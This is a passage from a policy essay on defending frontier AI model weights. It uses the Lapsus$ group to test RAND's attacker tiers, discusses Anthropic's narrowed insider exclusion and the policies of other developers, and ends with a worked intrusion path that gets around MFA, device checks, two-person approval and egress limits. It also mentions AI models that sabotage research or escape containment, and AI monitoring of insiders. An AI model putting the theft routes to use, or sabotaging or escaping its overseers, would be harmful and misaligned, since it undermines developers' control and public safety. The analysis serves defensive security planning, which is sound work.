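Suppose three people with no access to a developer spend two weeks and $5,000 attacking it. The operation takes six person-weeks of work on a small budget, so it belongs in OC2. If they use $4,000 of that budget to persuade an engineer with access to sensitive systems to hand over a login, the operation includes an insider and belongs in OC3, although the outsiders have no more money or skill than before.

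Not every bribe recruits the kind of insider RAND has in mind, who has significant access to sensitive resources. A support contractor who can only read customer tickets might not qualify. The accomplice may also work for a different company. Lapsus$ made its largest known offers to telecoms staff, who could carry out SIM swaps without working for the company under attack. That company's insider threat programme would probably detect nothing, because none of its own employees is disloyal. The attackers have still paid for access that helps them get in, and it is unclear where such an operation belongs on the scale.

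An operation's tier can therefore depend on whether someone at the target or one of its suppliers accepts a bribe after the attack has begun. A developer that plans only for OC2 assumes that outsiders will have limited means and that none of its staff or contractors with sensitive access will take their money.

### The dispute over "unsophisticated"

OC3 calls for experienced professionals, and people who studied Lapsus$ disagreed about how skilled its members were. In April 2022, the journalist Brian Krebs headlined an article *The Original APT: Advanced Persistent Teenagers*. He was playing on the industry term "advanced persistent threat", which usually means a capable attacker, often a state, that stays hidden in a network for a long time. In July 2022, Claire Tills of the security company Tenable titled her analysis *Brazen, Unsophisticated and Illogical*.

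The Board cites both pieces and takes a position between them. It found that the group's attacks did not always involve complex tools or methods. It also reports that researchers saw the wider class of attackers combine simple tools with advanced technical knowledge, and that some attacks showed a close understanding of how the target's business and engineering teams worked. By some accounts, Lapsus$ grew out of two earlier groups. One of them, Recursion Team, specialised in SIM swaps, forged emergency requests, and attacks that required knowledge of programming and security testing. If those accounts are right, some of the teenagers already had relevant experience.

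One security company estimated that 40 to 60 per cent of the group's compromises involved exploiting Active Directory, which also suggests technical ability. Someone who has talked a help desk into resetting a password still has to understand how a corporate network manages accounts before they can take over the network. But the Board does not name the company, say how many cases the estimate covers, or define exploitation. It lists the estimate under well-known flaws that victims had not fixed, and public tools automate much of the work of exploiting Active Directory. The estimate implies that the group did not exploit Active Directory in the other 40 to 60 per cent of compromises.

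Even if the estimate is accurate, it would not move Lapsus$ above OC3. RAND's experts gave an amateur a 40 to 60 per cent chance of exploiting a flaw that already has a fix. They gave a lone professional the same chance of expanding a foothold into wider access, and an OC3 operation a chance of more than 80 per cent. From the table, one would expect a competent small crew or a syndicate to succeed with Active Directory.

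Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for several abilities. The group's software was ordinary. Its members were very good at impersonating people, finding weak suppliers and recruiting accomplices, but bad at keeping quiet. The Board describes some thefts by the wider class of attackers as smash-and-grab attacks that missed more valuable data, and notes that attackers lost access to at least one victim because they boasted about it. Krebs's article is one of the Board's two sources for this, so "advanced" in his headline doesn't imply that the group was disciplined.

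RAND's definitions cover some of these abilities better than others. Up to OC3, they describe the attackers' skill only as expertise in information security. Experience in human intelligence, the craft of recruiting and manipulating people, first appears in the definition of OC4, which describes a team of 100 with state resources. Lapsus$ practised a crude version of it with a Telegram channel. The definitions below OC4 therefore omit what the group did best, although the scores for social engineering partly make up for this.

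### Does the scale underrate persistence?

The scale arguably underrates attackers who keep trying, because RAND's scores describe the chance that a single operation succeeds. A group that fails at one company can attack it again or move on to the next, and it loses little from each failure.

This calculation assumes that operations are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the odds of the next. If each succeeds with probability p, all n operations fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 5 per cent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51 per cent, over 14 operations and about 92 per cent over 50.

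| Chance per operation | At least one success in 5 | In 14 | In 50 | Attempts needed to pass 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 13% | 39% | 69 |
| 5% | 23% | 51% | 92% | 14 |
| 20% | 67% | 96% | Over 99.9% | 4 |

Nobody has published a success rate for Lapsus$, and the Board says only that the group did not succeed every time. A list of victims is not enough to calculate the rate, because it leaves out failed attempts. A hypothetical group with 12 victims might have made 15 attempts or 150, for a success rate of 80 or 8 per cent.

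All three rows of the table would receive a 1, RAND's lowest score, despite the large differences in risk between them. The difference between a 1 and a 20 per cent chance of success per attempt may not matter much to a planner who expects one attempt, but over 14 attempts the risk of at least one success is about one in eight at the lower rate and a near certainty at the higher.

Independence is a strong assumption, and it fails badly when one control blocks every attempt. Suppose a planner puts the chance of success at 5 per cent because one company in ten has a weakness that the attackers can use, and an attempt against such a company works half the time. The other nine companies have a control that stops the method completely. Fifty attempts against one randomly chosen company then have only about a 10 per cent chance of at least one success, because in nine cases out of ten the control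 blocks them all. If the attempts were independent, the chance would be 92 per cent.

The Board describes one such case, in which Lapsus$ targeted an American phone company and tried to take over the accounts of FBI and Department of Defense staff. Extra protections on those accounts stopped it. If the group had tried the same attack on 50 more accounts with the same protections, it would probably have failed every time. Security keys similarly defeat fake login pages, however many employees the attackers fool.

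One attempt can also make the next harder or easier. A failed attempt may alert the security team, which then resets passwords and warns staff, but the attackers may also learn from it how the help desk checks a caller's identity. They can also change methods. If security keys defeat their fake login pages, they can phone the help desk, buy a session token or look for a contractor with weaker protection. Lapsus$ used several such methods, so blocking one would still have left it a chance against a company that was vulnerable to the others. The formula for independent attempts is more realistic for a varied series of attempts than for 50 repetitions of one trick.

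The risk also depends on how a group spreads its attempts across companies. If it attacks 50 companies once each, with a 5 per cent chance of success each time, it will very probably break into at least one, even though the risk to each company is only 5 per cent. What is known of Lapsus$ fits this pattern better than a sustained attack on one target. A developer's security team needs to estimate how many attempts its own company will attract, but a government that wants to prevent the theft of any frontier model has to add up the attempts against every developer. The same attackers may therefore pose a serious risk to the public even if the risk to each company is modest.

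RAND's scores already account for some repetition. A crew that sends login requests to 200 employees over three weeks is carrying out one operation, and RAND's estimate covers the chance that at least one of the 200 approves one. The formula applies to further operations. Treating each message as a separate attempt, with RAND's score as its chance of success, counts the same persistence twice.

### What remains of the objection

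RAND's scale takes account of persistence against one target, because it ranks operations rather than groups and uses time as one of its criteria. If Lapsus$ had spent several months on a single developer with most of its members, that operation would have moved towards OC3, even if the group's reputation and its members' ages had stayed the same.

RAND's tier titles, such as "cybercrime syndicates" for OC3, are only examples, and its definitions do not refer to age, formal organisation or motive. Being a loose circle of teenagers therefore does not by itself place Lapsus$ in a lower tier.

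RAND could defend its treatment of insiders by citing SL3. There it tells defenders to assume that attackers have unexpected access or abilities, for instance because they have studied a system for longer than the people who built it. A developer that followed this advice would have prepared for much of what Lapsus$ did after it got in.

Reading a score as the total risk from a class of attackers also overlooks RAND's warning about repeated attempts. That warning is only useful to planners who know roughly how many attempts to expect. RAND indicates how often leading states can mount OC4 and OC5 operations, but gives no comparable figure for OC1, OC2 or OC3. Attempts are probably most frequent in these three lower categories, so that is where total risk would differ most from the score. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the definitions in 2026 without adding the missing figures. The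 omission is understandable because nobody has a reliable count of failed attacks by small crews, but it leaves planners to guess how many attempts to expect.

The rule for assigning defences has a related weakness, because its threshold of about 20 per cent applies to a single operation. If a lone professional has a 10 per cent chance of bribing an employee, the rule leaves controls against bribery out of SL2, whether the company expects one attempt or 30. RAND adjusted the packages after consulting experts, who may have had repeated attempts in mind, but the rule does not account for them. A planner could correct for this by estimating the number of attempts and applying the threshold to the combined risk.

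The scale also treats prior access as something an attacker either has or lacks at the outset. This works for a disgruntled employee but less well for a crew that starts without access and buys it halfway through, because the crew's starting position says little about the rank its operation will reach. RAND would presumably reply that the score of 1 for bribery at OC2 already reflects how rarely this succeeds, but that reply depends on the score being right.

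All of these gaps can be fixed without abandoning ranks. Other errors come from how people use the scale, such as ranking a group once and applying that rank to everything it does, assuming that young or disorganised attackers must be amateurs, and treating SL2 as protection against everyone short of a syndicate. If a company chose SL2 and then lost data through a bribed contractor, it could not fairly blame the scale, because SL2 explicitly excludes insiders.

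So the objection holds in a narrower form. Planners cannot use the scale to turn the risk from one operation into the risk from a year of them, though the scale does not systematically underrate persistent attackers. This limitation matters less for rare and expensive state operations than for cheap attacks by crews like Lapsus$, where it can change which defences a company thinks it needs.

### From teenagers to states

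The Board asked how companies with well-funded security programmes could expect to withstand crime syndicates and states if a loose group that included several juveniles had got in so easily. The question implies that they could not.

Part of that inference is sound. If a cheap method gets an outsider into a company, a better-resourced attacker can use the same method. For example, the Board thought any attacker with an interest in US national security could easily adapt the techniques used in the attempted SIM swaps on government staff. Because RAND's ranks are cumulative, a company that cannot stop OC2 operations cannot stop OC4 operations either.

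The Lapsus$ attacks added less to what was known about states' social engineering than the question implies, because RAND's scores for that vector already put a lone professional only one band below an intelligence agency. The gap is much wider for zero-days, where the lone professional scores 2 and the states 5. The attacks don't show how the victims would have fared against a zero-day, because Lapsus$ does not appear to have used one.

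The attacks also do not show that the victims' defences were weak throughout. A company can spend heavily on finding software flaws and still let an outsourced help desk reset an administrator's password. RAND stresses that investment against one category of attack does not compensate for gaps in another. An intrusion through the help desk exposes one such gap, but the rest of the company's security may have been good or bad. The Board describes many of the victims as "well-resourced", which indicates how much they spent without specifying which defences they spent it on.

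Another problem is that the most discussed companies are the ones Lapsus$ got into. The Board found that others resisted this class of attackers better, especially those that used app-based or token-based MFA or could quickly detect suspicious account activity. These companies faced similar methods, so the attackers' success was not inevitable. The number of such companies is unknown because failed attacks attract little attention and companies often do not report attacks.

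A developer that fixed every weakness Lapsus$ exploited would not necessarily be safe from states. In RAND's table, nine of the 38 vectors score 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5 (RAND's text gives the number as eight). They include getting an agent hired, defeating physical access controls and reading secrets from the signals that hardware gives off. Experience with teenage extortionists would not show a company whether it could withstand these methods.

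States would probably also behave differently once inside. A state that wanted to copy a model would want to avoid the sort of publicity that helped Microsoft cut Lapsus$ off. Some of the group's methods, especially public recruitment, might attract too much attention for a state to use them as Lapsus$ did. But a state that got in with a stolen login could stay much longer and choose what it took more carefully. That Lapsus$ got in so easily suggests that states could too, but the damage it did is a poor guide to how much a quieter intruder with the same access would do.

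## Which attackers do AI developers promise to keep out?

A frontier AI developer's safety policy can describe the security a model needs by the attackers to keep out, by one of RAND's security levels, or by a list of controls. Anthropic has used all three at different times. Its ASL-3 security standard, which it activated in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4, applies most clearly to a group like Lapsus$. The standard requires protection against attackers including criminal hackers, but excludes some of the employees they might bribe. Anthropic widened that exclusion eight days before it activated the standard.

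### The attackers named in ASL-3

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It called each set of technical and operational safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). One part of ASL-3 limited what users could get a model to do, and the other, the security standard, was meant to prevent theft of the model's weights.

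The security standard required Anthropic to be highly protected against most attackers' attempts to steal the weights. It covered hacktivists, criminal hacker groups, organised cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, Anthropic's own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It did not cover states that specifically target Anthropic, or roughly ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can build new attacks around zero-days.

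Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers criminal hacker groups of any size or budget, so it includes a crew like Lapsus$, and readers don't have to decide which of RAND's ranks a small crew belongs to. But the standard is vague about how much protection it requires against these groups. Anthropic put no numbers on "highly protected" or "most attackers", so even a successful theft would not prove that the company had failed to meet the standard.

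The ASL-3 standard also protects only the model weights. Lapsus$ usually targeted source code, and a group that copied Anthropic's training code could do serious commercial damage without ever reaching the weights.

Anthropic had published its planned ASL-3 controls, which it called non-binding, in October 2024. Several would hinder the kind of accomplice Lapsus$ advertised for. Employees' computers would run only approved software, which should stop someone from installing a remote-control program for an outsider. Access to the weights would require a hardware key, a stated justification and another employee's approval. Anthropic also planned an insider threat programme, fake weights as bait for intruders, and test attacks that simulate a disloyal employee. The plans covered outside suppliers' software at length, but no listed control specifically addressed the staff of outsourcing contractors,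 through whom Lapsus$ reached Okta's support tools.

### The footnote of May 2025

Until 14 May 2025, the standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic then amended a footnote to exclude "both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders", and called the change minor. An insider who is either sophisticated or compromised by a state now falls outside the standard, whereas the old wording excluded only insiders who were both.

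In this footnote, "sophisticated" refers more to access than to skill. Anthropic used it for insiders who have standing access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. An engineer with no espionage skills could therefore be a sophisticated insider. The table applies both wordings to the people a thief might use.

| Person whose access the thief uses | Before 14 May 2025 | From 14 May 2025 |
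|---|---|---|
| Employee with access to weight systems, acting alone | In scope | Out of scope |
| Employee with access to weight systems, bribed by criminals | In scope | Employee out of scope, criminals in scope |
| Employee without such access, bribed by criminals | In scope | In scope |
| Employee recruited by a state | Out of scope if highly sophisticated | Out of scope |
| Employee whose login an outside criminal has stolen | In scope | In scope, since the attacker is an outsider |

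Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's changelog, which *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) reprints. They refer to two abilities that would require ASL-3 security. CBRN-3 is the ability to help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. AI R&D-4 is the ability to do the work of an entry-level AI researcher.

For weapons, Anthropic worried that large numbers of people would use a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to lead to this. A universal jailbreak is a way of wording requests that reliably defeats a model's safeguards. Anthropic added that relatively few employees might be able to steal the model, so they did not significantly affect the risk. For AI research, it worried mainly that a model might sabotage the company from inside, which does not require anyone to steal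 the weights.

### Greenblatt's objection

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, criticised the change publicly soon after Anthropic activated ASL-3. He objected that lowering a requirement just before having to meet it defeats the purpose of a safety policy. He also doubted that the change was minor. Anthropic had not said how many employees could get access to systems that process weights, and Greenblatt thought it might be a large share of the technical staff.

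He also questioned whether Anthropic could be highly protected against organised cybercrime if it was not protected against these employees, since criminals commonly hack an employee and use that person's access. He added that employees can judge their company's security by asking themselves how easily they could steal the weights. But once the company no longer aims to stop them, they learn much less this way about whether it is keeping its promise.

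Greenblatt rejected Anthropic's reasons as well. Thieves might take a model for its commercial value, and the weights could then spread to people who wanted help building weapons. A model that speeds up AI research would also be useful to a hostile or less careful developer, even if the main danger inside Anthropic was sabotage.

The timing looks bad, but it doesn't show why Anthropic made the change. The company may have found in its final checks that it could not meet the old wording, or it may have decided that the old wording required more than the risk justified. Anthropic has publicly explained why it considered protection against these insiders unwarranted, but not whether it could have provided that protection.

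Anthropic's argument about jailbreaks applies better to some thieves than to others. A state that steals a model has good reason to keep it to itself, so few other people gain access. Lapsus$ offered Microsoft's source code as a public download. If a similar group did the same with model weights, one theft could give many people a model without safeguards, which is the outcome Anthropic feared from a jailbreak. Most of them could not run a frontier model at home, but someone with enough hardware could run it for the others. A jailbreak may still be the more likely route to that outcome, but Anthropic can block a jailbreak after discovering it, while it cannot recall published weights.

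The argument from small numbers depends on the figure Greenblatt asked for. If each employee with access has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of selling it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 50 employees sells within a year is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5 per cent. With 500 employees it is about 39 per cent. These numbers are invented, and a sold login would not necessarily be enough to copy the weights. But they show that "relatively small" could mean either a modest risk or a serious one.

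Anthropic's later policy partly supports Greenblatt on AI research. Version 3.4 recommends strong protection against theft for models that dramatically accelerate AI research. This threshold is higher than AI R&D-4, which is set at entry-level research work, so Anthropic has not contradicted itself. But it accepts that theft becomes dangerous somewhere between the two thresholds, and ASL-3 security would have had to cover models in that range until stronger protection was in place.

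### Can a company stop criminals but not insiders?

The two halves of the promise can conflict, depending on how the criminals use the insider. If an employee acts alone in stealing the weights, there is no conflict, because Anthropic has excluded that person from its promise and no criminal group is involved.

Impersonation is harder to separate from the insider problem than the wording implies. A criminal who logs in with a stolen session is an outsider, so Anthropic has promised to stop the attack. It can either keep the criminal from logging in or limit what anyone with that login can do, and the second defense works equally well against the real employee. A company that relied on the exclusion for insiders and did little to limit what its trusted staff can do would therefore have to stop nearly every impostor at login. Lapsus$ got past login at several companies by using sessions that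 had already passed the MFA check.

Anthropic's promise conflicts with its exclusion when criminals bribe an engineer who has access to the weights, because the standard covers the criminals but not the engineer. If Anthropic says the promise applies because the criminals are responsible for the attack, it needs controls that work against an engineer who is helping them, and the exclusion saves it little effort. If it says the exclusion takes precedence, a criminal group can put its attack outside the standard by paying the right person enough.

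The same reasoning applies to blackmail, but it does not apply to most help-desk workers and support contractors of the kind Lapsus$ approached, who would presumably have no access to systems that process weights. Anthropic has promised to guard against criminals who work through such workers, and those criminals would still need to take several more steps to reach the weights.

The developers' best reply is that Anthropic promised strong protection against most attackers, so a rare successful bribe would not break that promise. In 2024, RAND scored a small crew's chance of making progress through bribery at no more than one in five, and even a successful bribe might give only initial access. Few criminals know which engineers have the right access, and those engineers are well paid and have a lot to lose.

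A developer could also point out that it may still have controls against a threat its policy excludes. In 2024 Anthropic planned several controls against insiders, and it benefits from keeping them regardless of the footnote. Tighter controls on the people who work with the weights every day would slow their research. Excluding a threat would also be more honest than promising complete protection and failing to provide it.

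This reply is convincing about the company's security, because controls designed for outsiders and less privileged staff would also hinder many bribed engineers. It justifies the footnote's wording less well, because Anthropic could have excluded only employees who act on their own and still covered those working for a criminal group that is itself in scope. Readers outside the company cannot tell from the footnote whether the promise to stop criminals covers attacks through the engineers those criminals would most want to recruit.

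### What version 3 kept

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says that on its own it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations, because a developer that paused to improve its safeguards might fall behind competitors with weaker ones, leaving the world less safe.

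Anthropic's own plan still includes the ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The company promises measures at least as robust as before, although the details may change. The new policy does not repeat the 2025 list of attackers or replace the definition of a sophisticated insider, so the 2025 scope, including its exclusions, remains the best public guide to which attackers those protections are meant to stop.

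For these models, the industry recommendation is that a developer should be able to argue that theft of the weights will not make individuals or relatively small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Extortion crews matter under this test even if they have no interest in weapons, because they could publish the weights or sell them to people who do. Anthropic adds that developers will probably need precautions against "opportunistic theft", such as central control over outside applications and software updates. A crew that recruits an employee is hardly opportunistic in that sense, so it is unclear how much bribery these precautions should withstand.

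Anthropic recommends stronger security for more capable models. For a model that could replace scarce specialists in creating new chemical or biological weapons, it recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", while in its own plan it promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It also recommends roughly SL4 for models that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. At that threshold, the argument for safety should cover even users backed by leading states. SL4 is modest for that purpose, since RAND reserved SL5 for those states' top-priority operations.

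The recommendation for AI research also reverses the treatment of insiders. Under it, even malicious employees with the highest level of access should gain no significant ability to cause catastrophic harm. The controls should apply to contractors, the most privileged engineers and the chief executive, so a bribed engineer would clearly be in scope. Anthropic's own plan is less definite. It includes ambitious security research projects and logs of all critical AI development, which AI systems search for suspicious behaviour by human or AI insiders.

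These recommendations bind Anthropic in only a few circumstances. If it had a clear lead with such a model, it would delay development until it could make the recommended kind of strong argument for safety. If all its relevant competitors could already make such arguments, it would delay until it matched their safeguards. Otherwise, it may proceed without meeting the recommendation on insiders, as long as it explains its assessment of the risks.

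This question became pressing in November 2026. On 9 November, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the AI research threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus the next day that it had met the threshold. It based the decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress.

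According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic also delayed the first training stage of its next frontier model from November to January, partly to better protect the weights. The company said no security incident had prompted the delay. It had also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Both steps move toward the recommendation, but neither commits Anthropic to SL4 or to stopping every insider.

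### The other developers

The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework use RAND's security levels instead of their own list of attackers. They recommend roughly SL2 for models that could give significant help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. The company noted that one developer's security measures achieve much less if other developers do not take similar ones.

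By adopting the levels, Google DeepMind also adopts their exclusions, including that insiders aren't covered below SL3. Every level the framework recommends covers a Lapsus$-style crew that phones the help desk. If the same crew bribes an engineer, the recommended level covers it for a model that accelerates AI research, but not for one that helps users carry out cyberattacks. A thief could do harm with either model, and the size of the bribe need not depend on which one the engineer can reach.

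OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) bases safeguards on a model's abilities. According to the forum commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" ability in biology or chemistry triggers security controls. The framework lists controls such as access management, software supply-chain security and independent audits, but does not say which attackers they should defeat. The commentary also notes that OpenAI had not yet specified its response to the higher, "Critical" level.

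That omission became more important in August 2026, when OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) connects the rewrite with a model called Astra, which had come close to the critical threshold for cyber abilities. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by mid-November. In May it had issued a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, but it said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation (OpenAI, 2026).

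OpenAI's more recent explanations concentrate on a different danger, that a model will escape. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company isolates models in training from the internet and monitors what they do. Some of these barriers may also slow a human thief, but a company can contain its models well and still have a help desk that resets passwords for callers it hasn't verified.

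xAI made the broadest promise in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025. It claimed security sufficient to prevent a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models. Lapsus$ would meet that description with or without a bribed employee, because the promise has no exception for insiders. The breadth of the promise says little about the strength of the defences, but it would make a failure easy to recognise.

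| Developer | Attackers in scope | Excluded | Protected | Contractors and suppliers | A Lapsus$-style crew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3 protections | Criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, less privileged insiders, untargeted state attacks | Targeted state attacks, about ten state-level groups, sophisticated or state-compromised insiders | Weights | Planned checks on suppliers' software; little on contractors' staff | In scope, but unclear once it bribes someone with access to weight systems |
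| Anthropic, industry recommendation for automated AI research | All users and thieves, including those backed by leading states; all insiders | Developers bound by a credible safety regime need not treat one another as threats to their weights | Weights, use of the model and changes to it | Contractors explicitly included | In scope with or without a bribe |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Those covered by the recommended RAND level | Insiders at SL2; stronger states below SL4 or SL5 | Mainly weights | Covered through RAND's vendor measures | In scope from SL2; with a bribed insider, from SL3 |
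| OpenAI, 2025 | None named | None named | Models and the systems around them | Software suppliers covered; contractors' staff not singled out | No stated position |
| xAI, 2025 | Motivated non-state actors | States, by implication | Critical model information | Not specified | In scope with or without a bribe |

### Who checks

The companies do most of the checking themselves. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group may review decisions about safeguards, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Google DeepMind and xAI also rely mainly on internal review to decide whether their security is sufficient.

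Anthropic has the most detailed oversight arrangements. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and its chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. Their decision goes to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but it does not judge whether those procedures worked. Anthropic must commission a full outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model past the AI research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. It must also arrange an outside review of all or part of a report if the Trust requests one, though that review may stay private.

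One outside review shows what such checks can achieve. METR, which assesses the abilities and risks of AI models, reviewed the treatment of automated AI research in Anthropic's August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose that information had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. A reviewer with similar access could examine the insider exclusion and publish how many employees it covers, at least as a range.

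Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has also begun to work with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access much like an employee's. They could ask how easily they could steal the weights themselves, as Greenblatt wanted employees to do. Their accounts would also need protection, because an attacker could steal an evaluator's login as readily as an employee's.

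## Would Lapsus$'s methods have reached model weights?

Lapsus$'s theft of Microsoft's source code does not show that the group could have stolen a frontier model's weights. Programmers need copies of source code on their own computers so that they can change it. Almost nobody needs a personal copy of the weights, because staff and customers can send requests to a model that stays on the company's servers. A developer can therefore restrict access to the weights in ways that would make ordinary programming impossible if applied to source code.

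The Cyber Safety Review Board's list of what Lapsus$ and similar groups took includes source code, customer records and passwords, but no model weights. Any answer must therefore rely on a hypothetical intrusion that combines methods the attackers used elsewhere.

### From a contractor's account to the weights

Suppose a small crew wants a frontier model's weights and starts with a customer support contractor. The Board found that attackers could buy their first credentials for a few thousand dollars, which fits an OC2 budget. The crew then has to get through five steps, and a different control could stop it at each.

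| Step | Control that could stop it | A way round the control |
|---|---|---|
| Log in as the contractor | Phishing-resistant MFA | Persuade the help desk to register a new key, or take over a session that is already open |
| Connect a computer | Device checks | Register a new device, or control the contractor's computer remotely |
| Move from support tools to research systems | Separate networks and narrow permissions | Find a password or access key in a chat, a script or the code |
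| Get permission to read the weights | Approval by two people | Deceive or impersonate the second person, or pose as a program that needs no approval |
| Send the weights out | Egress limit | Find a copy outside the limit, or get someone to raise it |

FIDO2 hardware keys proved the most resilient form of MFA in the attacks the Board studied. Their weak point is the process for replacing a lost key, because an attacker who persuades the help desk to register a new one gets a valid login. One company now checks employees' identities by video before it resets their MFA. Keys also don't protect a session the contractor has already opened. Another company began fingerprinting its Slack sessions to detect when someone reused a stolen one.

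Device checks restrict logins to computers the company trusts. Attackers sometimes got past them by adding their own devices, so the check is no stronger than the procedure for approving new devices. The crew could also take remote control of the contractor's approved computer, as the attackers did at Sitel. Allowing only approved programs to run would block an unfamiliar remote-control tool, but not one the company itself uses. The Board describes attackers who used stolen credentials to log in to their victims' own remote-management tools.

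A support contractor should be able to see support tickets and little else. To get further, the crew would search for credentials that staff had left exposed. In one case the Board cites, attackers found a privileged password in a script on a badly configured network share. In another, they used stolen cloud tokens to assume a server's permissions, then created temporary credentials for nonexistent users. The second technique would be particularly useful against an AI developer. The programs that train and run a model have to read its weights, so an intruder who can pose as one of them may not need a researcher's login.

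Two-person approval would stop many intruders who use a researcher's login, because they would also have to deceive, bribe or impersonate a colleague. The colleague needs a reliable way to check the request. A chat message is not enough, since some attackers posed as employees on victims' internal Slack channels. Approval is also useless if the intruders have administrator rights over the approval system and can create both the account that makes a request and the account that approves it.

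The five controls protect the weights much better if they fail independently. Suppose each has a 20 per cent chance of letting a crew through. If the controls are independent, the chance of a crew getting past all five is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,100. But suppose the first four depend on the system that manages staff accounts, and one crew in ten gains control of that system. Those crews face only the egress limit, which raises the overall chance to about 1 in 50. These numbers are invented, but the weakness is realistic, because Lapsus$ often attacked such a system, Active Directory. A developer can reduce this weakness by managing access to the weights separately from its office accounts.

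The crew could avoid most of these barriers if it found a less protected copy of the weights. Thiergart (2025) said in a talk, *Security*, that researchers sometimes still had weights on their laptops. An attacker who controlled such a laptop would not need to cross into another network, get a colleague's approval or evade the egress limit. RAND's scheme prohibits such copies from SL2 upward by allowing weights only on servers.

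### Which controls developers report

In May 2025, Anthropic reported that it had more than 100 security controls under its ASL-3 standard, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers and covering attacks from first entry to final extraction. It now required two people to authorise access to the weights and allowed computers to run only approved software, both of which it had planned in 2024. It had also tightened its procedures for changing systems and introduced "preliminary" limits on how fast data could leave the environments that hold the weights. RAND's scheme adds such a limit only at SL4, so Anthropic adopted a version of it earlier than a developer following the scheme level by level would.

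In its report on the standard, Anthropic acknowledged that its first implementation would almost certainly not be perfect. A company's own list of controls also shows little about how strictly it applies them or whether they cover every copy of a model. Safety policies such as OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's are even weaker evidence, because they describe the security a model should have, which may differ from the security in place.

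Thiergart, who co-leads a cross-industry group working towards SL5, estimated in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3. She thought a few might have started on SL4 and some were still far behind. This was her impression, since companies do not publish their levels. If she was right, a typical developer then would have had security keys to keep out many impostors, but would still have been building the SL3 measures that make weights hard to copy once an intruder is inside.

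Against such a developer, Lapsus$'s methods could plausibly have reached the office network and some source code. They would probably not have reached weights that existed only on well-separated servers, unless the group had found a powerful access key or recruited an engineer. If researchers kept copies of the weights on their laptops, hijacking one laptop might have been enough to get them.

Anthropic, for one, has since added its restricted computing clusters. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes going much further, with data centres built from strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. RAND argues developers could build such centres with proven technology. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because limited connectivity and fixed software make them impractical for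 most other uses.

### How long would it take to copy a model?

A model with one trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes (TB) if the developer stores each parameter in two bytes, or about 1 TB if each takes one byte. Lapsus$ claimed to have taken 1 TB from Nvidia. A thief with computing power inside the network might shrink the file further by storing each parameter in half a byte, which usually makes the model somewhat less accurate.

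The size of model weights is a poor defence on its own. A connection of one gigabit per second can carry 1 TB in a little over two hours. Over five days, the length of time the intruders had access to Okta's contractor, the same theft needs only about 19 megabits per second, which a home internet connection can handle. The table shows how much an egress limit would change this. The sizes and limits are illustrative and do not describe any particular developer.

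| Size of the stolen file | No limit, 1 gigabit per second | Limit of 100 GB a day | Limit of 1 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 TB | 1.1 hours | 5 days | 500 days |
| 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 10 days | 1,000 days |
| 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 20 days | 2,000 days |

At a limit of 1 GB a day, an intruder with five days of access could copy only 0.5% of a 1 TB model, which is of little use. Copying the whole model would take almost three years, by which time the developer would probably have replaced it. The limit also gives the security team many more chances to notice the theft.

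How well a limit on outgoing traffic works depends on where the developer can apply it. A limit of 1 GB a day may suit a cluster that only trains models, but a cluster that serves customers has to send out the model's answers. If those come to 500 GB a day, the limit must be at least that high, and a thief who could disguise the weights as a tenth of that traffic would copy 1 TB in 20 days. The developer therefore also has to check what is leaving, or keep the weights in a separate part of the system that passes on only the model's answers. A network limit also doesn't stop someone who carries out a storage drive. Nor does it stop someone who has permission to raise the limit, though requiring two people to approve any change would address that.

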